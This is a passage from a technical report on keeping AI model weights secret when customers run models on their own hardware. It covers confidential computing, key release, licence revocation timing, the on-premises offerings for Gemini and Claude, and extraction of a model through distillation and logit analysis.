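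Their general rule is that the provider loses its assurance if another party controls the machine running the key service and only software enforces the policy. This could happen with NVIDIA's on-premises key service, depending on the details. The blueprint's worked example uses products from Fortanix, a security company, for attestation and key management. In NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the provider controls the policy for the model's key, while the customer controls infrastructure and availability. That division is sound in principle, but the customer's administrators might be able to get around it, depending on what protects the key service from them. NVIDIA mentions hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices for storing keys, as part of the key-release authority's equipment, and a provider would have good reason to insist on one.

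Pattern Labs and Anthropic also give advice on provisioning, which means preparing the model for delivery. Encrypting the weights for a customer leaves a plaintext copy on the provider's own servers. For the most dangerous models, they suggest either destroying that copy after encryption or training the model inside a TEE, so that no plaintext copy ever exists outside one. They advise against using one key for too many copies of a model, and they want the key service to log every use of the key. For particularly risky models, they suggest that a provider consider keeping the service disconnected except when a model has to load.

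A provider also needs to remove an old image's measurement from the approved list as soon as it learns of a flaw in that image. If it ships version 4 to fix a flaw in version 3 but leaves version 3 on the list, a customer can launch version 3, pass attestation without forging anything, receive the key and use the flaw to take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (an enclave is another name for a TEE).

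### Building the software inside the protected environment

A measurement identifies the software inside the TEE, but it doesn't show whether that software is trustworthy. The provider needs to know that it will not write the weights to a disk, and the customer needs to know that it will not leak prompts.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic would make the program a generic loader that receives the encrypted weights and the key, loads the model and answers requests. Anyone with the image could reverse engineer it, so the loader contains none of the provider's secrets. The provider can therefore let the other parties read its source code. The same loader can serve many models and does not need to change often.

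Reading the source code isn't enough to verify the compiled program, since whoever compiles it could add something. The paper's preferred solution is a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same file. One party builds the program and publishes it, the others build it themselves, and everyone compares the results. This only works if every stage is reproducible, including compilation, packaging into a container and final packaging for the TEE. Where that isn't possible, the parties can use tools that compare the compiled program with its source, or adopt a program that a trusted third party has built and checked.

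A typical image also contains third-party code, including a base operating system, a language interpreter and many libraries, and a flaw in any of it could expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only what the loader requires. The tools that build the image must also be secure. The two companies cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that a build process for Intel's SGX downloaded its tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

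In NVIDIA's blueprint, the provider builds the image, packages it in encrypted form and keeps its source code private. The parties agree on signed files, approved measurements, network paths and logging rules. NVIDIA doesn't require source review or reproducible builds, but says high-assurance deployments "may still call for" them. The provider loses nothing by this, since it wrote the code, but the customer has less reason to trust the code than under the Pattern Labs and Anthropic scheme and must depend more on controlling what leaves the virtual machine over the network.

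### What Hopper and Blackwell chips encrypt

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and extended it on Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200 and B300. Weights pass through several parts of the system before a GPU computes with them, and their protection varies from part to part. PCIe connects the main processor to a GPU, and NVLink, which is faster, connects GPUs to each other.

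| Where the weights or commands are | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine's main memory | Encrypted by the main processor | Encrypted by the main processor |
| PCIe link | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Contents of commands to the GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink between GPUs | No traffic in single-GPU mode; in eight-GPU mode, one virtual machine gets all the GPUs and switches | Encrypted across up to eight GPUs on B200 and B300 servers |
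| GPU's own memory | Closed to the host; encryption unconfirmed | Closed to the host; encryption unconfirmed |

Hopper and Blackwell servers differ mainly in how they handle NVLink, the connection between GPUs. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so it runs on several that constantly exchange intermediate results. According to NVIDIA's release notes, Hopper's standard confidential mode allows only one GPU per virtual machine. An alternative mode, Protected PCIe, gives a single virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. Blackwell servers with B200 or B300 chips encrypt the NVLink traffic itself.

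Sources disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in GPU memory, where they stay while the model runs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) write that they are. But they list PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink as the boundaries that the system encrypts, and they measured no overhead from encrypting memory. NVIDIA's blueprint refers to "protected" GPU memory, which could mean encryption or only a block on outside access. In the blog post *GPU Confidential Computing*, mohakchugh reports that NVIDIA's H100 documentation gives the same memory bandwidth with confidential mode on or off. This is consistent with unencrypted memory but doesn't prove it, since a fast enough circuit might encrypt with little loss of bandwidth.

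On balance, the evidence suggests that the memory is isolated but not encrypted, and a provider would be unwise to assume otherwise. Either method should keep out a malicious administrator, but encryption would be an extra obstacle to an owner who can attach instruments to the memory chips.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this because NVIDIA keeps much of the design private. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a study of Hopper, pieced the system together from scattered documents and experiments. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University presented the most detailed security study so far, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), at the MLSys conference. They compared NVIDIA's patents with its open-source code, watched the drivers communicate with the GPU and intercepted calls to the encryption library.

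Many of the researchers' findings support NVIDIA's account. When the virtual machine and the GPU first connect, they establish 44 separate keys for the traffic between them. Confidential mode also hides 99.78 percent of the GPU's control registers, settings that host software could otherwise use to inspect or direct it. The researchers identified six paths by which data crosses the PCIe link.

Gu and colleagues also found that some information is not encrypted. The driver sends commands to the GPU through a queue in memory that the host can read. The commands are encrypted, but the records that organise the queue are not. The first entry in the queue's address table is the table's own address, so the researchers located the queue by searching memory for a location that contained its own address. From there, they followed pointers to the sizes and counts of messages. The timing of messages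 and the signals that coordinate the two processors are also visible. These findings do not reveal the weights, and the researchers conclude that the system protects bulk data, but they regard the exposed details as a possible starting point for other attacks.

### The cost in speed

NVIDIA advertises that models in confidential mode run at up to 98 percent of normal speed. Its test used Qwen3.5-397B on a server with B300 GPUs. The published results range from 92.5 to 99 percent, depending on the length of the text and the number of simultaneous requests.

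Independent measurements are recent and few. In June 2026, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) presented what its authors believed were the first public benchmarks for Blackwell. They found that earlier work had mostly tested only a single Hopper GPU. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference. Asad and Grunseid, whose paper is also from June 2026, work at Confidential.ai, so both teams have some interest in the results. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), by academics at ETH Zurich, compared TEEs on Intel processors with those on the H100.

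| Measured by | Hardware | Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out, 4 to 256 requests at once | 2.0–7.5% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Same model, 8,192 tokens in and 1,024 out | 1.0–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out, 32 requests | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Same model and workload | About 3% |
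| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B on unmodified software, 16 to 64 requests | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B on patched software, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out, 1 to 32 requests | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training two in-house models | 10–13% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Language-model inference, such as Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processors, no GPU | Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Under 10% in most tests |

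Asad and Grunseid ran each test twice on the same machine, with confidential mode on and off. They traced most of the slowdown on a single GPU to the commands that the main processor sends it. The arithmetic inside the GPU was hardly any slower. A command takes about 3.5 microseconds to submit normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, roughly 12 more. One test with vLLM needed about 185 commands for each step of text generation, so the extra submission time should add about 2.2 milliseconds per step. Confidential mode actually added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51.

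Software can avoid most of this by bundling commands into a CUDA graph. The 34 to 39 percent loss has a related cause. SGLang, another program for running language models, normally copies each new token back to the main processor while the GPU keeps working. In confidential mode, the unmodified version makes the GPU wait for the copy. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker almost eliminates the loss. NVIDIA's own test included fixes of this kind, so a customer who turns on confidential mode with standard software may get far less than 98 percent.

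With several GPUs, the encryption on NVLink cuts the speed of joint operations between them by about 10 percent. Software can't remove this slowdown, though the operator can reduce the traffic by dividing the model differently. The effect on users depends mostly on the length of the answers, because the GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt. With eight B200s and prompts of 1,024 tokens, Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of about 14 percent for answers of 256 tokens and only a few percent for answers of 2,048.

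Loading the model is also much slower. Transfers from the main processor to a GPU ran at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, depending on the test, compared with 51.6 without it. At those rates, filling a B200's 183 gigabytes of memory takes 18 to 52 seconds instead of under four, which hardly matters for a service that loads its model once.

The Intel results might interest customers with small models, because Chrapek and colleagues found that running a model confidentially on a processor without a GPU could be cheaper in some cases. The performance loss under TDX rose to between 12 and 24 percent when a model needed two processors in the same server.

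Speed no longer seems a serious objection to confidential computing for a large model on current hardware with patched software. None of these tests shows whether the protection works, and Asad and Grunseid explicitly assume that it does.

### What the design does not protect against

NVIDIA excludes several kinds of attack from its blueprint, including side-channel and physical attacks on the hardware. In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secrets from indirect signals such as timing or power use. Gu and colleagues could see message sizes and timings that might be used in such an attack, though nobody has shown that they lead to the weights. The exclusion of physical attacks matters more here than it would in a guarded cloud data centre, because the server is in the customer's own building, where the customer has ample opportunity to try one. General advice from ANSSI, the French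 government's cybersecurity agency, fits this case. It advises users to adopt confidential computing only where the expected security benefit exceeds the development cost, and to account for the remaining risks in their planning.

The design also does not cover faulty code inside the virtual machine. Attestation confirms that the approved program is running, but not that the program is free of bugs. An inference server must process any text, images or files that users submit, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a mistake in handling this input could let an attacker run their own code inside the TEE, where the weights are in plaintext. They give the same warning about the libraries the server relies on, including PyTorch, which much AI software uses. The customer's staff are well placed to look for such bugs because they can send the server as many requests as they like.

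The last major exclusion is a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a provider that keeps its encrypted weights and its key service in one Amazon cloud account. An attacker who takes over the administrator's login finds the weights in storage, adds themselves to the release policy and has the service decrypt the weights, all without breaking any encryption or forging any attestation. A malicious administrator could do the same, or could approve an image that copies the weights out, and the hardware would then attest to that image correctly.

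## The Weight Custody Manifest and machine-readable licence terms

NVIDIA's blueprint leaves the parties to decide which rules the key broker applies. Suppose a contract lets a bank run a model for customer service on eight particular GPUs in Frankfurt until the end of June. The broker can't apply those terms until somebody rewrites them as values that software can compare with an attestation. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside TEEs, published an open standard for this purpose, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM).

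### From contract to manifest

According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, OPAQUE released WCM as a developer preview with a specification, a Python toolkit and a set of tests. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said existing confidential AI protects the customer from the model, whereas "WCM protects the model from the customer." This slightly overstates WCM's novelty, since NVIDIA's blueprint already aims to protect both.

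The model's builder approves the conditions in advance, and the key broker checks them much as it does in NVIDIA's design. WCM could add a common format, so that a provider can write its conditions once and have different brokers apply them.

Contrast, software from the confidential-computing company Edgeless Systems, uses a comparable format for machine-readable conditions. Its manifest is written in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. For AMD processors, the manifest gives the product name, the accepted measurement, the minimum firmware level and the permitted virtual machine settings. Intel processors have their own list of measurements. The manifest also contains hashes of the workload owner's keys. Each hardware or software condition is a value to match or a minimum to reach, so the checking software only has to compare values.

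Licences also need expiry dates and a way to revoke them. *Agent Manifest SDK*, a toolkit for recording the approved configuration of an AI agent, has both. Its example manifest names an issuer, expires 90 days after issue and carries a digital signature. A separate command revokes a manifest and records the reason, such as a compromised key. The checking software reports whether a manifest is valid, mismatched, expired or revoked. An expiry date works without further messages from the issuer, but a revocation has no effect until it reaches the checking software.

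### What OPAQUE has tested

WCM's public test suite has 91 checks in four levels: 32 at the first, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. All 91 pass, but they run on synthetic evidence, with invented certificates in place of the chip makers' real ones, and they skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process and releases a placeholder key, so it is no closer to a real deployment. A pass shows that the reference code follows its own rules, but a provider still has to test the hardware it plans to use.

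OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers hosted on Azure and Google Cloud. If so, the protocol works with evidence from real chips. But these are the company's own reports, and successful runs with a cooperative operator are little evidence of how the protocol would handle one who is trying to cheat. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of the toolkit produced identical output across 5,948 files, which is evidence that the software is consistent but not that the hardware is secure.

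Neither set of tests covers attestations forged with a key taken from a chip. According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE refers users to the research on such attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

A provider could also reasonably ask that OPAQUE not control the WCM standard, and want somebody else to test it. Siddique has applied the same principle to TRACE, a format for evidence of what AI software does while it runs. He said in an announcement by the Linux Foundation, which now governs TRACE, that such evidence works as a standard only if the vendor producing it does not control it.

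### How long use continues after revocation

WCM is meant to let a provider withdraw access if the agreed conditions change. If the broker only stops releasing keys, the model keeps running until the machine restarts. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* tells operators to plan for reboots and for an emergency shutdown of key release, but a well-maintained server might run for months without restarting.

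The provider can deal with this by issuing permissions that expire. Software inside the TEE stops the model when the permission expires unless the broker has renewed it. Suppose each permission lasts L days, the machine renews it only on expiry, and the provider decides to revoke it at a random moment. The time left is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to L days, so use continues for L/2 days on average and L days at worst. The average is 12 hours with one-day permissions and 15 days with thirty-day permissions. Fifteen days may not matter if the customer has failed to pay a bill, but it is a long time if the customer is using the model to attack other people's computers.

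Short permissions make the customer more dependent on the broker. Suppose the connection fails for three days, again starting at a random moment. A machine on one-day permissions has half a day left on average, so it loses about 2.5 days of service. A machine on thirty-day permissions stops only if it had less than three days left, which has a 10 percent chance (3/30). It then loses 1.5 days on average, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 days, or 3.6 hours. The table also includes a seven-day permission.

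| Length of permission | Average use after revocation | Longest use after revocation | Chance that a three-day outage stops the model | Average service lost in that outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 100% | 2.5 days |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 43% | 15 hours |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 10% | 3.6 hours |

A sensible customer would renew early. A machine that renews a thirty-day permission every day always has at least 29 days left, so a three-day outage never stops it. But the same margin means that a revocation takes effect only after 29 to 30 days, instead of 15 on average.

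All these figures apply only if the weights stay in protected memory, since revocation can't recall plaintext weights that somebody has already copied. The TEE could attest that it has erased its key and weights, but this wouldn't prove that nobody had copied them first. The provider can still refuse to supply new versions, which helps if it replaces its models every few months.

### Machines without a connection

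The provider can avoid the delay by sending a signed order to stop, but only if the customer lets the order through. A customer who expects the order can block it by unplugging the network cable, and software inside the TEE can't distinguish a blocked order from a broken connection. When no messages arrive, the software must either stop the model or keep running it until the permission expires.

A government network with no outside connection is permanently in this position. Its staff could renew permissions by hand, copying a fresh attestation from the machine onto a portable drive, taking it to a connected computer and bringing back a new permission. If they make the trip once a month, each permission has to last at least a month, or the model stops between trips. No choice of L gives the provider quick revocation and an isolated customer uninterrupted service. If the model must keep working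 through 90 days of isolation, a customer whose permission the provider has revoked can also use it for up to 90 days.

The problem remains when the key service runs on the customer's premises, as in NVIDIA's arrangement. The model can renew its permission locally, but the provider still has to tell the local service when to refuse renewal. The site also needs current certificates and related records to verify attestations, and NVIDIA lists their expiry among the failures operators should expect. The container version of NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* also lists this, along with key broker outages.

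An isolated machine also needs a clock that its owner can't change. If the software reads the date from the host, the owner can set the date back each month and make a thirty-day permission last for years.

*Condition-Bounded Credentials* (2026), a draft internet standard, proposes permissions with no fixed expiry date. Each permission depends on a key that can't leave the hardware and is available only while the approved software is running under the required conditions. If the conditions fail, the key disappears and the permission ends. Another system can check the permission without contacting the issuer, which suits an isolated site. The scheme would stop a machine whose software has changed. But a provider may also want to revoke permission because of an unpaid invoice or a new export rule, which the machine can't detect by measuring its own state. For those cases, an isolated machine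 still needs an expiry date or a message from outside.

### DeepContract

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had already built a system, described in *DeepContract*, that keeps checking a licence while the model runs, though only for small models. They wanted to let owners grant and later revoke the right to use a model on somebody else's device. According to the abstract, earlier authorisation methods kept out unauthorised users but could not stop authorised ones from redistributing or abusing the model.

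DeepContract requires the parties to first sign a contract with terms such as an authorisation period, a verification interval and a security level. The owner uses the contract to generate an encryption key, the encrypted model and the code for an SGX enclave. This code combines the user's inference program with the owner's control program, and the enclave's measurement covers both. While the model runs, the enclave reports usage to the owner, and the system ends the authorisation if the user breaches the contract.

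The main engineering difficulty was memory, because the enclave had 128 megabytes and VGG16, an image-recognition network, takes up 500. DeepContract therefore loads encrypted weights as it needs them, and checks, decrypts and uses them in parallel. It encrypts each layer with a baker's map, which rearranges the weights much as a baker stretches and folds dough. Zhuang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could repair an encrypted model by retraining it. Retraining did not restore acceptable accuracy, even with 25 to 30 percent of the original training data.

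DeepContract's controls made it 23 percent slower than Occlumency, a system that runs models in an enclave without protecting their weights. At less strict security levels, it was 8 to 13 percent slower.

DeepContract runs the owner's control program beside the model, so it can cut off a model that is already in use. A broker that only checks machines at launch can't do this. The verification interval seems to play the same role as L in the earlier calculation, so a short interval again means quick revocation and heavy dependence on the connection. DeepContract itself would not suit a large language model, because a 60-gigabyte model is more than 450 times the size of the enclave's memory and SGX does not protect a GPU. But a provider could put a similar control program inside the confidential virtual machine in NVIDIA's design, which would have enough memory, and the broker could check the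 program's measurement before releasing the key.

### Which terms a machine can check

Software can enforce a licence term if the TEE or the broker can observe whether the customer is complying. Many real licences also include terms that software cannot enforce this way. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* describes the licence for Meta's Llama models, which restricts commercial use above certain numbers of users, forbids using Llama to train competing models, and limits where and for what purposes people may use it. The table sorts common terms by what software could check.

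| Term | What software can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Type and identity of the attested chip | A key extracted from a genuine chip |
| Software version | Measurement and minimum firmware level | Flaws in the approved version |
| Time | Expiry date, using a protected clock | Revocation before the expiry date |
| Number of uses | A counter inside the TEE | An old copy of the counter that the owner has restored |
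| Place | Identity of the chip and speed of its replies | Exact location |
| Number of users | Accounts on the machine | Several people sharing one account |
| No training of competing models | Volume and pattern of requests | What the customer does with the answers |
| Purpose | Whether an approved filter is running | Why the user asked |

Providers that want to charge for each use of a model need a reliable count. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming “Open AI”*, complain that developers who distribute open weights often have no way to earn money from them. A counter inside a TEE could let them charge per use, but the count has to survive a restart. If the TEE saves it to an ordinary disk, the machine's owner can copy the disk when the count is at 100, use the model another 10,000 times and then restore the copy. Encrypting the count does not help, because the TEE would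 still accept the old copy as genuine. The TEE needs storage that the owner can't reset to an earlier state, or a remote service that stores the latest count.

Location is hard to check because an attestation identifies a chip but not where it is. A provider can approve only chips that it knows are in Frankfurt, but the owner can move them. Timing gives some evidence of location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server sends a chip a fresh challenge and receives the signed reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A server in Frankfurt could therefore rule out a chip in Singapore, but not one in Paris or Prague.

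The bank in the earlier example may use its model only for customer service. An employee who asks for a summary of a customer's spending may want to answer that customer's question or decide whether to give them a loan, and the TEE receives the same text in both cases. The provider can replace the term with one that a broker can check, for example by approving only software that includes a particular content filter. The attestation then confirms that the filter is running, but the filter can check only the wording of the request. Full logs would give the provider more evidence, but the bank chose to run the model itself to keep those records in-house. The filter could instead send only the number of requests it had refused, which would reveal less about the bank's customers but give the provider much weaker evidence of misuse. Beyond that, the provider has to rely on whatever parts of the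 contract a court will enforce.

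## Gemini and Claude running in customers' data centres

Google and Anthropic both let customers run their proprietary models outside the provider's own cloud. In 2025, Google announced that it would offer Gemini on customers' own premises. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called it the first proprietary frontier model available this way, when Anthropic and OpenAI offered nothing similar. By December 2026, customers could also run Claude in their own buildings. Gemini can run on a server that the customer owns, so Google depends on the hardware to keep the weights secret, whereas Anthropic depends more on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which installs and runs the machines itself.

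### The Gemini appliance

Google sells its on-premises systems as Google Distributed Cloud. Shirodkar (2025), the Google vice-president then in charge of it, said customers could buy the NVIDIA Blackwell systems for Gemini from Google or their preferred suppliers. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* names one such machine, the PowerEdge XE9780, and describes a Gemini licence priced per server.

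Cirrascale, a San Diego company that runs AI servers for other organisations, began offering Gemini in April 2026 (Cirrascale, 2026). Customers can choose a connected server or an air-gapped one, which has no link to any outside network. Most of the public detail about how this product protects the weights comes from an interview with Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The article describes a Google-certified Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs and confidential computing. Driggers said that either Cirrascale or the customer owns the hardware, not Google. The server can be in a Cirrascale data centre or the customer's building, and a customer who buys the server can still have Cirrascale manage it.

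The server keeps the model only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. If someone does anything "against confidential compute", Driggers said, the machine shuts down and records a marker of the violation. The machine then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. To install a new version of Gemini, the customer connects the server to Google over a private link. Customers who can never allow a connection receive a replacement server with the new version, and Cirrascale promises to erase the old one.

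Driggers did not explain how an air-gapped server gets its model back after a power cut. If permanent storage holds no copy, the service stays down until somebody brings a copy. It would be more practical to keep an encrypted copy on disk and the plaintext weights only in volatile memory. But the server's owner could then copy the encrypted file, and the server would need some way to get the key on site each time it restarted.

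Google's own description differs from the interview. Sambi (2026) wrote in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, on the day of Cirrascale's announcement, that the air-gapped version runs on hardware supplied by Google and the connected version runs on the customer's own. Driggers described an air-gapped server that Google does not own. The two accounts are compatible if Google supplies the server and somebody else buys it, but neither company says so. It is also unclear which models are on offer. Driggers promised "full blown Gemini", whereas Sambi announced a preview for connected customers of the latest Gemini Flash models, Google's faster and cheaper line.

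### What possession of the server allows

VentureBeat's article adds that even physical possession of the server does not give access to the weights. This is the reporter's wording, not a quotation from Driggers. Google and Cirrascale do not make the claim in their April announcements, and Cirrascale's announcement does not discuss the security of the weights.

The claim seems reasonable for a thief who unplugs the server and takes it away, because the plaintext weights are lost when the power is cut and a disk would contain at most an encrypted copy. It is also plausible for a dishonest administrator, because confidential computing is designed to stop that kind of attacker.

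Protection is much less certain against an owner who attaches instruments to the server while it is running. NVIDIA excludes physical attacks from the protection its design offers, and the memory on its GPUs is probably isolated but not encrypted. The automatic shutdown helps only if the machine detects the attack. Changed firmware would show up in a measurement, and a sensor could detect an open case, although Driggers did not say whether the server has such a sensor. But an instrument that only records electrical signals changes nothing that the software can measure. The marker would not help either if the attack succeeded the first time, because the attacker would already have the weights or the keys.

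Google may have unpublished evidence about physical attacks. A provider considering a similar product should ask which events trigger the shutdown and whether anyone outside the companies involved has tried to extract the weights from a running server.

### Claude in AWS AI Factories

AWS launched AI Factories in December 2025 to put its AI equipment in customers' data centres (AWS, 2025). According to TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure*, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said they work like a private AWS region. AWS added Claude a year later (Amazon, *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations expand*, 2026). Customers use it through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models.

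The customer provides the space and the power, and AWS deploys and operates everything else. According to Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026), AWS supplies the networking, the storage and the AI chips, which may be its own Trainium chips or NVIDIA's. Amazon lists the Turkish bank Akbank among organisations "looking to" bring Claude on-premises. Another, the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, told Amazon that it was still exploring the idea. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, reported that customers supply the hardware and that Akbank is already using the service, but Amazon's own account is more reliable on both points.

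In this arrangement, AWS does the work that the customer's administrators would otherwise do, and the customer only needs to send requests. Anthropic already trusts AWS to run Claude in AWS's own data centres, so the main new risk comes from people who can physically reach the equipment in the customer's building.

That group may include more than the customer's staff. Larry Carvalho, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, pointed out that somebody has to install and maintain hardware at each site, and that AWS has partners who can do this for Outposts, its older on-premises product. AWS did not answer TechTarget's questions about its capacity for this work. AWS also lets several organisations share one AI Factory, so the organisation that controls the building may host equipment that others depend on.

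Amazon states that inference happens in the customer's data centre, so Claude's plaintext weights must be in the accelerators there. AWS manages the equipment, so it presumably delivers new versions of Claude. Amazon does not appear to have explained where it stores the weights when the model is not running, or what happens if somebody opens a server.

Amazon's main technical assurance is Zero Operator Access, a feature that its Nitro v7 hardware provides for both Trainium chips and NVIDIA GPUs. Nitro is AWS's own hardware and firmware for running its servers. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026) describes Nitro v7 as a new generation of network cards that take networking work off the main processor. Infobae, citing TechCrunch, reports that Nitro v7 was one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its usual environments.

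The best independent evidence on Nitro is from an earlier version. AWS hired NCC Group, a security consultancy, to review the design, and NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claim that its staff cannot read customers' data (AWS, 2023). This is useful evidence for a bank worried about AWS employees, but weak evidence for Anthropic, because NCC Group was not asked whether a bank could extract another company's model from a server in the bank's own data centre.

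The table compares the two arrangements.

| | Gemini through Cirrascale | Claude through AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machine | Cirrascale or the customer | AWS supplies it and apparently keeps ownership |
| Who operates it | Cirrascale, with some controls for the customer | AWS |
| Who can physically reach it | Staff of Cirrascale or the customer, depending on the building | The customer's staff, and AWS's staff or contractors |
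| Where the weights are | In volatile memory, according to Driggers | In accelerator memory during use; storage unclear |
| How updates arrive | Over a private link to Google, or with a replacement server | Presumably through AWS |
| What happens on tampering | The server shuts down, records a marker and has to go back | Unclear |

### Promises about data and promises about weights

Most of the companies' public promises are about protecting the customer's data from suppliers. On its product page, Cirrascale assures customers that their data never leaves their infrastructure. Amazon promises that model providers have no access to customers' content, and that neither they nor AWS will train models on it. Driggers's description of the shutdown is the most specific promise from either arrangement about protecting the provider's weights from the customer.

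The same hardware can support both promises, as in NVIDIA's blueprint. AWS's *AI Factories* page says Nitro's restrictions are designed to keep everyone, including AWS, out of a customer's AI workloads, a claim broad enough to cover both promises.

But evidence that a system protects a customer's data does not show that it protects the model's weights from the customer. A customer has no reason to break into a server to read its own prompts, so an AI Factory could protect a bank's records for ten years without anyone having tested whether the bank could take the weights. Marketing can also blur the difference. Cirrascale tells customers that their models will run "fully within your control", but Google would not want that control to include the weights.

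### Copying abilities through answers

An authorised customer can copy much of what a model does without bypassing any of this hardware, by training its own model on the answers it is entitled to receive. In this technique, called distillation, the original model is known as the teacher and the new one as the student.

The customer writes a large number of prompts, records the teacher's answers and throws out the bad ones. It then fine-tunes the student to reproduce the rest, one token at a time. Training reduces this quantity:

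loss = −[log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(tₙ)]

Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and each p is the probability the student assigns to one of these tokens, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.1.

The student learns more from each answer if its training data also includes the teacher's probabilities. Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph a 90 percent chance of showing a dog, 9 percent for a wolf and almost nothing for a car. A student trained only on the label "dog" doesn't learn from it that dogs look more like wolves than like cars. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean made this argument in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which popularised distillation.

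The quality of the copy depends on the student model and the prompts. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters liked their answers, but the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style and had hardly improved on tasks that the training examples did not cover well.

Later attempts to copy a model's abilities by training on its outputs worked better. In its 2025 paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported fine-tuning smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by trial and error. DeepSeek owned R1 and could use its full written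 reasoning, which many providers now hide from customers, partly to prevent this kind of copying.

In February 2026, Anthropic and Google described attempts to distil their models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax. Google's threat intelligence group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. These are the companies' own findings about their rivals and customers, and outsiders can't check them.

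Anthropic's figures average out at fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. A provider can recognise such a campaign by comparing many accounts, but only if it sees the traffic.

A customer with its own server would not need fraudulent accounts. Suppose an answer averages 1,000 tokens and the server generates 5,000 tokens per second across all its users. Sixteen million answers would then take about 37 days. Cirrascale's pricing options include a flat fee per server, under which the extra answers would cost the customer almost nothing. The licence may forbid training a competing model, but the hardware can't enforce that term.

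### Recovering part of the model from its scores

Distillation produces a new model that behaves like the original. A customer can sometimes also recover some of the original's weights from its outputs. Carlini and colleagues showed how in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. It calculates the scores from a shorter list of numbers, the hidden state, whose length is called the hidden width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights:

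z = W h

Here h is the hidden state, a vector of d numbers, and z is the vector of scores, one for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. W has V rows and d columns. V is often 100,000 or more, while d is usually a few thousand. Every score vector is a combination of the d columns of W, so all possible score vectors lie in a space of at most d dimensions.

A toy model with four tokens and a hidden width of 2 shows what this reveals. The rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). The customer doesn't know W or the hidden states and sees only the scores in the last column.

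| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Scores for the four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5) |
| D | (4, 3) | (4, 3, 7, 5) |

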